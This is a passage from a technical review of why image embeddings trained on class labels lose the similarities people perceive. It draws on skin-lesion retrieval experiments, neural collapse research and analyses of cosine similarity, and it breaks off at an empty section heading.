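The CHAI team took its images from a public competition described in *Skin Lesion Analysis Toward Melanoma Detection* (Codella, Gutman and colleagues, 2017). Clinicians take such images with a dermoscope, which magnifies the skin and removes reflections from its surface. Of the 600 test images, 117 showed melanoma, the most dangerous skin cancer. Another 90 showed seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth, and 393 showed benign nevi, or ordinary moles. The 2,000 training images had a similar mix. All but one of the competing systems produced little evidence for their diagnoses that a person could interpret.

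The CHAI team wanted evidence that clinical staff of any skill level could use, so it had a non-expert group the lesions by how similar they looked. Within each diagnosis, this person sorted the melanomas into 20 groups, the keratoses into 12 and the moles into 15. The melanoma groups averaged about 25 images and the mole groups nearly 120.

The team scored human similarity by counting how many of a query's $k$ nearest neighbours came from its own group, then averaging over queries. If the groups within each diagnosis were equally large, random retrieval would find about 0.7 such neighbours among 20. Uneven groups would raise that figure.

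### Measuring the diagnosis

The team scored the diagnoses with the AUC, short for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of melanomas that a system catches against the share of harmless lesions that it wrongly flags, as the threshold for raising an alarm moves from strict to lenient. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen melanoma gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless lesion, with ties counting half:

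$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1}{n_+n_-}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+}\sum_{j=1}^{n_-}\Big(\mathbf{1}[s_i>s_j]+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i=s_j]\Big)$$

$s_i$ is the score of a melanoma, $s_j$ is the score of a lesion that is not a melanoma, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of each. In CHAI the score comes from the neighbours' votes. Suppose $k$ is 20, two melanomas have 9 and 4 melanomas among their neighbours, and three harmless lesions have 6, 4 and 1. The melanoma with 9 scores higher than all three harmless lesions. The melanoma with 4 scores lower than the lesion with 6, the same as the lesion with 4, and higher than the lesion with 1. The AUC is (3 + 0 + 0.5 + 1) / 6 = 0.75.

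An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Plain accuracy would be misleading here, because a system that never diagnosed melanoma would classify 483 of the 600 test images correctly but have an AUC of 0.5.

### Training on triplets

All six embeddings in the experiment started from AlexNet, a network design from 2012, which earlier researchers had trained on photographs of faces. The CHAI team picked that version because it was one of the few available networks that had learned from human skin. Four of the embeddings used a triplet loss. In each step, the network receives two images that count as similar, $a$ and $b$, and one that counts as dissimilar, $c$:

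$$L=\max\Big[0,\;1+D(a,b)-\tfrac{1}{2}\big(D(a,c)+D(b,c)\big)\Big]$$

$D$ is the squared Euclidean distance between two embeddings. The loss is zero when the dissimilar image's average distance from the similar pair exceeds the distance between the pair by at least 1. For example, if $D(a,b)$ is 0.5, $D(a,c)$ is 1.0 and $D(b,c)$ is 1.4, the loss is 1 + 0.5 − 1.2 = 0.3, so training would move $a$ and $b$ together and push $c$ away.

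The choice of $a$, $b$ and $c$ determines what the network learns. To train on diagnoses alone, the team could pair any two melanomas as $a$ and $b$ and use a mole as $c$, the dissimilar image. The groups let them be stricter and require $a$ and $b$ to come from the same group. They had two rules for choosing $c$, which differed in how they treated "cousins", images with the same diagnosis but from different groups. Under the hierarchical rule, $c$ always had a different diagnosis, so training never pushed cousins apart. Under the non-hierarchical rule, $c$ could come from any other group, so it could be a cousin.

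These are the results with 20 neighbours:

| Embedding | Training material | Melanoma AUC | Neighbours from the query's group, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Faces only | 0.712 | 5.47 |
| Fine-tuned baseline | Diagnoses, with an ordinary classification loss | 0.745 | 5.77 |
| Disease | Diagnoses, with triplets | 0.775 | 4.90 |
| Joint | Diagnoses and a separate set of groups | 0.752 | 6.07 |
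| Non-hierarchical | Groups within diagnoses, cousins pushed apart | 0.769 | 7.30 |
| Hierarchical | Groups within diagnoses, cousins left alone | 0.783 | 6.97 |

### Better diagnosis, fewer similar neighbours

The clearest evidence for the meaning gap comes from comparing the baseline and disease embeddings. Triplet training on diagnoses raised the AUC from 0.712 to 0.775, while the number of neighbours from the query's group fell from 5.47 to 4.90. The AUC rose and the same-group count fell at all five values of $k$ the team tried between 3 and 40. In an example the team printed, the disease embedding's third result for a dark lesion was a pale one.

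The fall is modest, at about half a neighbour in 20, but it may understate the loss of similarity within each diagnosis. Each group lies within a single diagnosis, so a neighbour can share the query's group only if it also shares its diagnosis. An embedding that improves at diagnosis will tend to return more neighbours with the right label, which should raise the same-group count and offset some of the loss.

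Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the network to name the diagnosis, raised both measures slightly, to 0.745 and 5.77, so learning diagnoses does not always reduce agreement with human similarity judgments. The choice of loss seems to matter, but the team also changed the network's design. The fine-tuned baseline had 4,096 numbers per image, while the triplet embeddings had 1,024 and used a layer that averages each feature over the whole image. The experiment can't separate the effect of the triplets from that of the new design.

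### Adding the non-expert's groups

Training on the groups reversed the fall. The hierarchical embedding returned 6.97 neighbours from the query's group, about two more than the disease embedding. Its AUC was also higher, at 0.783 against 0.775, but that difference is too small to interpret because the test set had only 117 melanomas, which gives each AUC a standard error of almost 0.03 by a standard approximation. At $k=3$ the disease embedding was slightly ahead, by 0.734 to 0.729. Training on the groups therefore seems to have improved similarity by the non-expert's standard without clearly worsening diagnosis.

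Pushing cousins apart produced the most same-group neighbours, 7.30, with an AUC of 0.769. This makes sense, since the non-hierarchical rule sometimes separates two melanomas because they look different, which helps keep groups together but does not help identify melanoma. Again, the difference in AUC could be due to chance.

One weakness is that the same person may have sorted both the training and the evaluation images. The team trained the hierarchical embedding on 1,000 grouped images and kept the rest for evaluation, so the network could not memorise the answers. But the scores show only that it learned this one set of groupings.

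The joint embedding gives a better test, because its groups came from the separate sorting that ignored diagnosis. It still returned 6.07 same-group neighbours under the other sorting, compared with 4.90 for the disease embedding. Some of the non-expert's sense of similarity carried over between the two sorting tasks. If one person did both, the result shows that this person was consistent, but not that other people would agree.

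CHAI trailed the leading diagnostic systems even in 2018. Its best AUC, 0.786 with 40 neighbours, would have placed it 11th among the 23 competition entries, the best of which reached 0.874.

### Showing where two images differ

Codella and colleagues also worried that users couldn't tell which parts of an image had affected the distance. Their system therefore produced a map for each query and result. The last layer of the network has 1,024 filters, and each filter produces a coarse grid showing where its feature appears. The map for the query adds up these grids, giving more weight to features on which the two images differ:

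$$A(i,j)=\sum_{z}g_z(i,j)\,\big(f_z^{\,q}-f_z^{\,r}\big)^2$$

Here $g_z(i,j)$ is the response of filter $z$ at position $(i,j)$ in the query, and $f_z^{\,q}$ and $f_z^{\,r}$ are the filter's average responses for the query and the result. The weights grow with the difference between these averages, so if two lesions have the same colour but different edges, the filters for edges dominate the map. A user who expects the highlighted area to show why the images match could therefore misread it.

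The team compared the maps with outlines of the lesions using the Jaccard index, which divides the area two shapes share by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match. The index was 0.176 for the disease embedding and 0.208 for the hierarchical one. The disease embedding drew on wide areas of the image, including some that were probably irrelevant. Training on the groups made the comparison focus more on the lesion, although the overlap was still small.

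### Teaching a system to explain itself

The meaning-gap papers extended a framework that Hind, Wei and colleagues (2018) proposed in *TED* for teaching explanations along with decisions. The framework is modelled on how a new loan officer learns from a supervisor both which applications to reject and what reason to give, such as "insufficient salary". Each training example contains the input $X$, the correct label $Y$ and an explanation $E$, and the system learns to predict both $Y$ and $E$.

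In the simplest version, each combination of label and explanation becomes a separate class. Hind and colleagues tested this on noughts and crosses, using 4,520 board positions, each with a preferred move and one of four reasons for it, such as blocking the opponent. The network gave the right move and reason for 96.3% of the test positions. But a short list of rules had generated all the moves and reasons, so the test mainly shows that a network can learn simple rules.

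For skin lesions, Codella and colleagues used the 47 groups from CHAI as the explanations. The diagnosis was $Y$ and the group was $E$. Neighbours could then supply both, as a new lesion would get its diagnosis and its group from a vote in which closer neighbours counted for more. The vote is only useful if the embedding places the right lesions nearby, so the team designed a loss that works on pairs of images. For diagnoses it is:

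$$L_Y(a,b)=\begin{cases}1-\cos(f_a,f_b) & \text{if } a \text{ and } b \text{ have the same diagnosis}\\[4pt]\max\big(\cos(f_a,f_b)-0.75,\;0\big) & \text{if they have different diagnoses}\end{cases}$$

The embeddings of the two images are $f_a$ and $f_b$. The loss for groups, $L_E$, has the same form but applies the upper line only to images from the same group. As in CHAI's hierarchical rule, training leaves out pairs of cousins altogether. Some invented pairs show the difference:

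| Pair | Cosine similarity | Loss with label pairs | Loss with group pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two moles from one group | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Two moles from different groups | 0.6 | 0.40 | Pair left out |
| A mole and a melanoma | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| A mole and a melanoma | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

Label pairs train the network to bring any two moles together, whether or not they look alike, while group pairs train it to bring together only lesions that the non-expert had put in one group.

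The researchers used AlexNet again, this time with 64 numbers per image. They trained the embeddings on 100,000 pairs from 1,600 images and set aside 400 others for choosing settings. The 2019 version gives these results for the competition's test images, with between 1 and 20 neighbours:

| Training of the embedding | Diagnosis accuracy | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classification by diagnosis | about 70% | 26% |
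| Label pairs | about 72% | 16% |
| Group pairs | 72–73% | about 34% |
| Ordinary classification by group | 67–70% | about 44% |

Label pairs slightly improved diagnosis but reduced group accuracy from 26% to 16%. Group pairs improved diagnosis slightly more and had twice the group accuracy of label pairs. As in CHAI, a loss that pulls together all images with the same diagnosis did worse than ordinary classification by the non-expert's standard. The two experiments used the same images, the same 47 groups and the same kind of network, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

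An ordinary classifier trained on the 47 groups matched them better than the new loss did. Searching its embedding gave about 44%, ten points more than group pairs, but diagnosis accuracy fell by several points.

The best embedding's diagnostic accuracy of 73.3% is also only modestly above the 65.5% that a system would score by calling every lesion a mole, since 393 of the 600 test images are moles. The difference is about 47 images.

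The group figures are also odd. For both embeddings that learned only from diagnoses, group accuracy was identical to four decimal places whether 1, 2, 5, 10, 15 or 20 neighbours voted. Diagnosis accuracy changed slightly, as expected when more neighbours vote. The researchers did not explain why group accuracy stayed fixed. The cause might be a peculiarity of the embeddings or a mistake in the calculation. Until someone explains it, CHAI's neighbour counts are the more reliable evidence of a meaning gap.

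### Photographs and smells

The longer 2018 paper tested the pairwise loss on two other kinds of data. One was about 10,000 photographs that people had rated for beauty and for 11 related attributes. The beauty rating served as the label and the attributes as the explanation. The network had to place each photograph in the bottom, middle or top third for beauty. An ordinary network was right 41% of the time, and an embedding trained on both the beauty and attribute ratings reached 53% at its best.

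Training on label pairs did not make the explanations worse in this experiment. Neighbours in the label-pair embedding predicted the attributes slightly better than neighbours in an embedding from ordinary label training, at every number of neighbours the team tried. A network that predicted beauty and attributes directly, without neighbours, did better than either. The loss of human information in the skin experiments did not appear with photographs, perhaps because the beauty rating depends closely on the attributes. When the team predicted beauty from the attributes alone, it got the right third 79% of the time.

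The other collection described 476 molecules by their chemistry and by how they smelled to 49 people. The label was pleasantness, and the explanation was a set of 19 other descriptions, such as "musky" or "burnt". Training on both kinds of pairs gave the best accuracy for pleasantness, 65% against 52% for the stronger of the two standard methods. The test set had only 69 molecules, so the difference was nine molecules. No method was clearly better at predicting the descriptions.

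Neither collection included similarity judgments. Two photographs with matching attribute scores might look quite different, just as two people of the same height and weight might. Only the skin lesion part of this work therefore came close to measuring how similar images look to people overall.

Hind, Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions*, described the explanations in the 2019 experiments as "synthetically created". They hoped future work would use explanations written by people, ideally experts. The description does not quite fit the skin groups, since a person did make them, but that person was sorting pictures and had not been asked for reasons.

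### Whose similarity do the groups record?

People who sort lesions within each diagnosis never compare a melanoma with a mole. Other evidence suggests that people often think a melanoma looks more like a mole than like another melanoma. Roads, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *The easy-to-hard training advantage with real-world medical images*, showed 112 novices sets of nine lesions and asked which two of the outer eight looked most like the one in the middle. The researchers used 3,024 of these answers to place 237 lesions on a map, with similar ones close together. Melanomas and harmless lesions overlapped heavily.

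The CHAI groups cannot record this kind of likeness. A mole that looks almost identical to a melanoma counts as a mismatch. That may be right for a diagnostic system, because showing a harmless lookalike beside a patient's melanoma could be dangerous. But the CHAI score therefore mixes human similarity with correct labels, so a high score doesn't show that the neighbours are the ones people would choose freely.

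Non-experts may also judge the similarity of skin lesions differently from dermatologists. In *Categorization-driven perceptual learning changes perceived similarity*, Jacoby and Kellman (2026) asked 31 students to rate the similarity of pairs of lesions from 1 to 9, before and after 500 rounds of practice with ten diagnoses. The students' accuracy on new images rose from 17% to 73%. Their average similarity rating rose from 5.57 to 6.23 for pairs with the same diagnosis and fell from 4.24 to 3.97 for pairs with different diagnoses.

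The students' similarity judgements had moved towards the diagnoses. The change was large for some conditions, such as haemangiomas (growths of blood vessels), whose pairs gained 2.21 points. Pairs of basal cell carcinomas, a common skin cancer, lost 0.37. Jacoby and Kellman had dropped three students who learned too little, so the average shift describes people who learned well. It still suggests that labels and perceived similarity may differ less for trained clinicians than for the non-expert who sorted the CHAI images. Clinicians might also have grouped those images differently.

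### What nobody measured

The networks in these experiments are old. AlexNet was already six years old in 2018, and the exact figures are a poor guide to current systems. Newer networks alone did not remove the mismatch. *Words are all you need?* (2022) reported a large gap between human similarity judgments and 611 pre-trained models for images, audio and video.

The claim about trust has less support than the one about similarity, because neither the CHAI experiment nor the meaning-gap papers tested it. Codella and colleagues expected trust to grow when predictions and explanations matched a user's intuition, but they did not show users the neighbours and ask whether they believed the diagnosis. The CHAI team left the effect on adoption for future work. Hind and colleagues wrote in 2020, without testing it, that similar cases can help an expert in the field but not an ordinary end user.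 *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation* (2023) describes a later pilot study of skin-image search, which concluded that the tool was easy to use but still had to earn trust before it could become routine.

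## Why does training on labels lose similarities that people see?

In the skin-lesion experiments, triplet training on diagnosis labels improved diagnosis but returned fewer lesions from the query's own group. Much of the reason is that none of the loss functions includes a term for how alike two items of the same class are.

### What the loss functions reward

Most classifiers learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss. The network turns an item into an embedding $z$, and its final layer holds a list of weights $w_j$ and a constant $b_j$ for each class $j$. The score for a class is $w_j^\top z+b_j$. For an item whose correct class is $y$, the loss is:

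$$L_{\text{CE}}=-\log\frac{e^{\,w_y^\top z+b_y}}{\sum_j e^{\,w_j^\top z+b_j}}$$

The fraction is the probability that the network gives to the correct class, so the loss approaches zero as that probability approaches 1.

Suppose each embedding has two numbers, the weights are (1, 0) for "butterfly" and (−1, 0) for "moth", and both constants are zero. A butterfly at (3, 0) scores 3 for butterfly and −3 for moth, which gives a butterfly probability of 0.9975 and a loss of 0.0025. A butterfly at (3, 5) is 5 units away but has the same scores and the same loss. The loss would be the same whether the second number tracked wing colour perfectly or varied at random.

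Real embeddings have many directions that don't affect the predicted label. With two classes, the prediction depends only on the difference between two scores, and so on a single direction in the embedding. Assuming the usual linear final layer, the 512-number version of Liu and colleagues' butterfly network has 511 other directions that don't affect the predicted label, but Euclidean distance counts all 512 equally.

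Spreading a class out along the direction that matters raises the loss. Butterflies at (1, 0) and (5, 0) have losses of 0.127 and 0.00005, an average of 0.063. If both moved to the midpoint, (3, 0), the average would fall to 0.0025. In general, for fixed weights, the loss at a class's average position is never higher than the average loss of its members, so moving every member there never raises the loss and often lowers it.

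Metric learning trains the distances themselves, but usually with the same information. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Metric Learning with Structural Matching*, Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2021) describe the goal as a distance that reflects semantic similarity "defined by labels". The standard triplet loss is a simpler form of the one that trained the skin embeddings, with a reference $r$, an item $p$ that has the same label and an item $n$ that has a different one:

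$$L_{\text{triplet}}=\max\big[0,\;D(r,p)-D(r,n)+m\big]$$

$D$ is again the squared distance, and $m$ is a chosen margin. With a margin of 1 and $D(r,n)=9$, the loss is zero whenever $D(r,p)$ is 8 or less. The loss would therefore be zero for a butterfly at a squared distance of 1 from the reference and for another at 7, regardless of which one looks more like the reference.

In the example of four invented butterflies at the start of this report, two orange and two brown, swapping the positions of orange B and brown C raised the embedding's agreement with people from four of eight comparisons to all eight. The swap does not change the cross-entropy loss, which is a sum of one term per item, each depending only on that item's position and label. B and C have the same label, so the sum contains the same terms in a different order. The triplet loss, summed over all possible triplets, is unchanged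 for the same reason. Any loss that uses only positions and class labels has the same value for both embeddings.

However, a network computes each item's position from its pixels, and similar images tend to produce similar outputs, so it can't place items arbitrarily. Any similarity that survives within a class comes from this tendency, not from the loss.

Some losses penalize differences within a class. *Rethinking preventing class-collapsing in metric learning with margin-based losses* (2020) shows that the contrastive loss, which pulls together every pair with the same label, reaches its minimum only when each class occupies a single point. The triplet loss has many minima, including some that keep a class spread out. This may help explain why training on label pairs reduced group accuracy so much in the skin experiments.

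### Neural collapse

Networks trained for long enough with cross-entropy also approach one point per class. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues after a network already labels nearly every training image correctly. This is common practice, because the loss can keep falling when there are no mistakes left to correct. They trained 480 networks, using three designs and seven image collections, and found four patterns that developed together:

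- **Within classes:** The embeddings of each class converge on their average.
- **Between classes:** The class averages become equally far from the overall centre and equally far from each other.
- **Weights:** The final layer's weights for each class point in the same direction as that class's average.
- **Decisions:** The network picks the class whose average is nearest.

They called the whole pattern neural collapse. If $h_{i,c}$ is the embedding of image $i$ in class $c$, $\mu_c$ is the class average, $\mu$ is the overall average and there are $C$ classes, the first two patterns are:

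$$\text{Ave}_{i,c}\,(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)^\top\to 0,\qquad \cos(\mu_c-\mu,\;\mu_{c'}-\mu)\to-\frac{1}{C-1}$$

With three classes, the cosine between any two class averages is −1/2, so they point 120° apart. With ten classes, the cosine is −1/9 and the angle is about 96°. In a fully collapsed embedding, a cat would be as far from a dog as from a lorry. The embedding would no longer show which classes are more alike, or which images within a class are.

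Explanation by example would also stop working. If every stored moth photograph sits at the same point, a new photograph is equally far from all of them, so the choice of the "nearest" one is arbitrary.

Papyan and colleagues regarded collapse as beneficial because accuracy on new images and resistance to disturbances improved during the same phase of training. Having one well-separated point per class works very well for classification, but the researchers did not compare distances with human judgments of similarity.

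Ordinary training usually stops short of full collapse. In *Neural Collapse by Design*, Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026) attribute this to scale, because a network can lower its cross-entropy loss by making its scores larger without improving the angles between embeddings. When they fixed all embeddings and weight vectors at length 1 and changed the loss, their networks came within about 5% of full collapse by their measures, on datasets that included ImageNet.

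### What survives collapse

Collapse on training images need not carry over to new ones. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured both with the same ratio:

$$\text{relative spread}=\frac{\text{average of }\lVert h-\mu_y\rVert^2}{\text{average of }\lVert \mu_c-\mu\rVert^2}$$

If images typically lie 1 away from their class average and the class averages lie 10 away from the overall centre, the ratio is 0.01. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the ratio fell towards zero on the training images but not on the test images. The same difference appeared across five image collections and several network designs. In some cases even the training images kept a noticeable spread.

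This reply is weaker than it first appears for explanation by example. Liu and colleagues, for instance, chose their examples from the training images, which are the ones that collapse. If those images collapse completely, all stored images of a class are equally far from a new photograph, wherever the network places it. The reply is stronger when a system searches images that the network never trained on, such as a shop's new catalogue.

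A better reason for optimism is that nearest-neighbour search depends on the order of distances, not their size, so the tiny differences left after collapse can still rank neighbours well. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested what those differences contain. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five mismatched pairs, such as "airplane and dog" and "cat and ship", and trained a network on the five labels until it showed the signs of collapse.

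Within each of the five clusters, the original two classes still formed separate groups. To measure this, the researchers split each cluster in two without using labels, treated the halves as new classes and trained a simple classifier on the embeddings. The classifier identified the original ten classes with over 93% accuracy on test images, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels. The groups were still visible after 1,000 passes through the training data.

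But people can easily tell an airplane from a dog without help. Yang and colleagues also trained on the 20 natural groups of five classes in CIFAR-100. In one group, bicycles and motorcycles were mixed together but separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. In another, crabs and lobsters were mixed. When the classes were grouped at random instead, those inside each group separated much better. The differences most at risk are therefore subtle ones, such as those between two moths or two moles. A system trained on the natural groups might well return a motorcycle as the nearest neighbour of a bicycle.

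Theory also suggests that the outcome depends on more than the loss. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) examines the supervised contrastive loss, which pulls images with the same label together and pushes images with different labels apart. Minimising this loss collapses each class of training images to a single point, but need not collapse new images. Among the solutions that minimise the loss, the one with the smallest weights does collapse new images, and no linear classifier can then identify their subclasses better than by guessing.

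*A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) derives settings that keep some spread within each class. Spread is necessary for meaningful neighbours but not sufficient, since swapping B and C leaves it unchanged.

Whether collapse is harmful depends on how the embeddings are used later. Hui and colleagues describe a limiting case in which a network learns to sort ten kinds of image into two groups of five and maps all the images in each group to a single point. A classifier that uses these embeddings can name only one kind per point, so it is right at most 20% of the time. They also trained networks on two broad groups, such as animals and vehicles, saved versions with different amounts of collapse, and retrained each version on the original classes. Versions that started out more collapsed ended up less accurate.

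Koromilas and colleagues found the opposite. Their more collapsed networks transferred better to other tasks, with an average relative improvement of 5.5%. The two results may be compatible, because Hui and colleagues tested for distinctions that the training labels had erased, which are closer to what people need when they compare two items of the same class.

Earlier layers may keep more of the similarities that people see. In a small network for handwritten digits, Hui and colleagues found that the last layer collapsed first and most, and the first layer least. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) builds a map of connections for each class in each layer, and finds that these maps become more variable within a class late in training, even as the last layer collapses. The added variability could reflect differences that people notice, or it could be noise. An earlier layer is worth trying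 as an embedding, but it isn't necessarily closer to human judgment.

### Rescaling can change the neighbours

Even without any collapse, a network's predictions do not determine its neighbours. Take a query $q=(1,0)$ and two stored items, $a=(1.1,3)$ and $b=(2,0)$. The weights of the final layer are (1, 0), so each item's score is its first number. Now shrink the second axis to a tenth of its size:

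| | Original | After shrinking the second axis |
|---|---|---|
| Position of $a$ | (1.1, 3) | (1.1, 0.3) |
| Scores of $q$, $a$, $b$ | 1, 1.1, 2 | 1, 1.1, 2 |
| Distance from $q$ to $a$ | 3.00 | 0.32 |
| Distance from $q$ to $b$ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nearest neighbour of $q$ | $b$ | $a$ |

The scores stay the same, but the nearest neighbour changes. This would also be true if the network used the second axis. With weights of (1, 0.2), item $a$ would score 1.1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.7. After the change, weights of (1, 2) would give the same score, 1.1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.7.

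In general, let $h$ be an embedding, $W$ the table of final weights and $D$ any linear transformation that can be undone. Then:

$$h'=Dh,\qquad W'=WD^{-1},\qquad W'h'=WD^{-1}Dh=Wh$$

If an embedding is rotated or stretched and the classifier's final linear layer is adjusted to compensate, its scores and predictions stay the same. Rotation preserves all distances, and stretching every axis equally preserves the order of neighbours, but stretching the axes unevenly can change both the distances and the order.

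The effect can be large. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) applied such transformations to a small network trained on CIFAR-10. When the most stretched direction grew 20 times as much as the least stretched, 37% of the images got a different nearest neighbour by cosine similarity, yet no prediction changed. Cain also reports that about 28% of the ten nearest neighbours changed in a test on handwritten digits, but the measured overlap, a Jaccard index of 0.72, corresponds to replacing only about 16%. The index divides the number of shared neighbours by the size of the combined set, and each replacement lowers the first and raises the second.

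Cain inserted these transformations into small networks after training. They prove that networks with identical predictions can have very different neighbours, but not that trained networks differ this much in practice. Training limits the scale somewhat, for example through weight decay, which penalises large weights.

There is some evidence that ordinary training doesn't fully determine which classes end up as neighbours. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) describes ten networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts, each representing an image with only two numbers. Some classes were neighbours in all ten networks. Others had different neighbours across networks, and "frog" was between two classes in four of them. The paper suggests that some classes are so alike that separating them would hurt accuracy, while others can go in several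 places equally well. Two numbers leave little room to place ten classes, so larger embeddings might behave differently.

### What cosine similarity can and cannot reveal

Cosine similarity ignores length, so it stays the same when all axes stretch equally, but it can change when they stretch by different amounts. In the example above, the cosine between $q$ and $a$ rises from 0.34 to 0.96 when the second axis shrinks.

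Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied this in a simple recommendation model. The model gives each user and each item an embedding and predicts a user's interest from the product of the two. They compared two common ways of discouraging overly large numbers. One penalises the combined table of products. Under that penalty, stretching the user embeddings and applying the opposite stretch to the item embeddings changes neither the penalty nor the predictions.

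When the model has no limit on embedding size, one permitted stretch gives every pair of different items a cosine similarity of exactly zero, while another gives quite different values. The team also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, and different reasonable stretches produced very different patterns of similarity.

The other penalty applies to user and item embeddings separately and makes the cosine similarities unique. Steck and colleagues did not settle whether those values are the most meaningful ones. They expected deep networks to have similar or worse problems, because different layers often have different penalties, but they did not test this.

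Bouhsine (2026) replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that the problem is how people train embeddings, not the cosine. Requiring every embedding to have length 1 during training generally rules out uneven stretches, because they would change the lengths. Rescaling the embeddings afterwards can't undo a stretch that has already changed the angles. Many current systems, including CLIP, train with length-1 embeddings.

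Both sides are right, but about different systems. Setting every item's length to 1 removes one source of arbitrary neighbours, but it does not supply the missing information about human similarity. Orange B and brown C can still be in the wrong places, and a label-based loss will not correct them.

A separate result concerns the weights for the labels, which researchers often compare to see which classes a network treats as similar. Nielsen (2026), in *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations*, proves that these comparisons can be meaningless in ordinary classifiers. Adding the same list of numbers to every label's weights raises all the scores for an item by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. It can change the cosine similarity completely:

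| Added to every label | Label 1 | Label 2 | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 1) | 0.8 |
| (−0.75, −0.75) | (0.25, −0.25) | (−0.25, 0.25) | −1 |
| (−1.25, −0.25) | (−0.25, 0.25) | (−0.75, 0.75) | 1 |

Centring the label weights so that they average zero removes this particular freedom. But Nielsen gives examples of centred weights where two labels with a high cosine similarity can never tie for the top probability, while two labels with a low cosine similarity can. The proof does not apply to the cosine similarity between two image embeddings.

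Nielsen and Grivas (2026) show in *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us* that the cosines between label weights are informative when a classifier can give one item several labels, because together these cosines determine which combinations of labels are possible. For a classifier that ranks labels against each other, the relevant cosines are those between differences of label weights.

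Cosine similarity can also differ from human judgment in a consistent direction. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that cosine similarity between embeddings from BERT, a language model, underestimated how similar frequent words were to other words, and even to other uses of the same word, relative to human judgments. They still found the effect after accounting for words with several meanings, and traced it to how often words appeared in the training data.

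### Features that people do not notice

A label can also reward features that predict the class but mean nothing to a person. Suppose that most moth photographs come from a camera that leaves a faint grain in the image. Grain predicts "moth", so training stretches it. Let each embedding hold ten times the strength of the grain, then wing colour, with 1 for orange and 0 for brown:

| Photograph | Grain | Colour | Embedding | Distance from the query |
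|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.9 | orange | (9, 1) | |
| Moth X | 0.9 | brown | (9, 0) | 1 |
| Moth Y | 0.7 | orange | (7, 1) | 2 |

The nearest neighbour is brown moth X, because its grain matches. The label would be correct, but a person who can't see the grain would probably choose the orange moth and find the result puzzling.

*Are Nearby Neighbors Relatives?*, a 2019 paper on music, proposes a way to look for this problem. The method alters recordings in controlled ways, some too slight for a listener to notice, and checks whether distances between the embeddings stay consistent with distances between the sounds. If a change that nobody can hear moves a recording a long way, the embedding is responding to something that listeners don't use. The method can find such features but doesn't estimate how common they are. The closest evidence in the meaning-gap work is that the embedding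 trained on diagnoses drew on wide areas of skin outside the lesion.

Embeddings can lose features that people use to judge similarity. Many networks end by averaging a grid of features from different parts of the image. Zhao and colleagues point out that this discards information about where each feature was. A butterfly with an eye-spot on its upper left wing and one with an eye-spot on its lower right wing could have the same average, although a person would see the difference at once.

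Their alternative compares the grids directly by finding the best match between parts of one image and parts of the other, then adding up the similarities of the matched parts. A user can therefore see which parts contributed. Because this is slow, the system first finds candidates using ordinary averages, then applies the detailed comparison only to the best ones. It improved retrieval on collections of birds, cars and products, but those tests score results by label, so they do not measure whether the neighbours looked more alike to people.

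### Coarse labels, fine labels and captions

How much training can erase depends on how many different items share a label. A collection of 1,000 images contains 499,500 pairs. If the classes are equally large, 50% of those pairs share a label when there are two classes, 9.9% when there are ten and 0.9% when there are 100. Training on finer labels therefore pulls fewer pairs together.

Ordinary fine labels mark the four butterflies as different rather than the same, but they don't capture how different people judge them to be. If each butterfly had its own label, full collapse would place them all at equal distances from one another, so the embedding couldn't show whether A is more like B or C.

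Finer labels help only if they match differences that people can see. Otherwise, they can separate images that look alike. Yang and colleagues split each CIFAR-10 class into two at random, which gave 20 labels for ten visible kinds of image. Early in training, the embeddings formed ten clusters. By the end, they had largely separated into 20, although traces of the ten kinds remained.

Class hierarchies supply some of the missing order among classes, which ordinary classifiers may get wrong. *Learning Representations For Images With Hierarchical Labels* (2020) takes label embeddings from a network trained only to classify and notes that they need not preserve the order of the hierarchy. But a hierarchy does not order the images within its lowest classes. The non-expert's groups helped in the skin experiments because they added a lower level based on appearance.

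Captions can preserve differences that class labels lose. CLIP-style training ties each picture to its own caption, so swapping the positions of two pictures in the embedding usually changes the loss. But if an orange butterfly and a brown one are both captioned "a butterfly on a leaf", swapping them leaves the loss unchanged.

For the four butterflies, the alternatives compare as follows:

| Training signal | Result if training fully succeeds | Left undetermined |
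|---|---|---|
| "Butterfly" or "moth" | All four may share one point | All likeness among the four |
| A separate label for each | All four are equally far apart | Which ones are more alike |
| Species group, then wing colour | A is close to B, and C to D | Likeness within each colour |
| Captions | Depends on whether captions mention colour | Anything the captions omit |

This comparison is based on what each loss rewards. Real networks also keep similarities that no loss rewards, so networks trained with different losses may differ less than the comparison suggests.

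### When label training preserves human similarity

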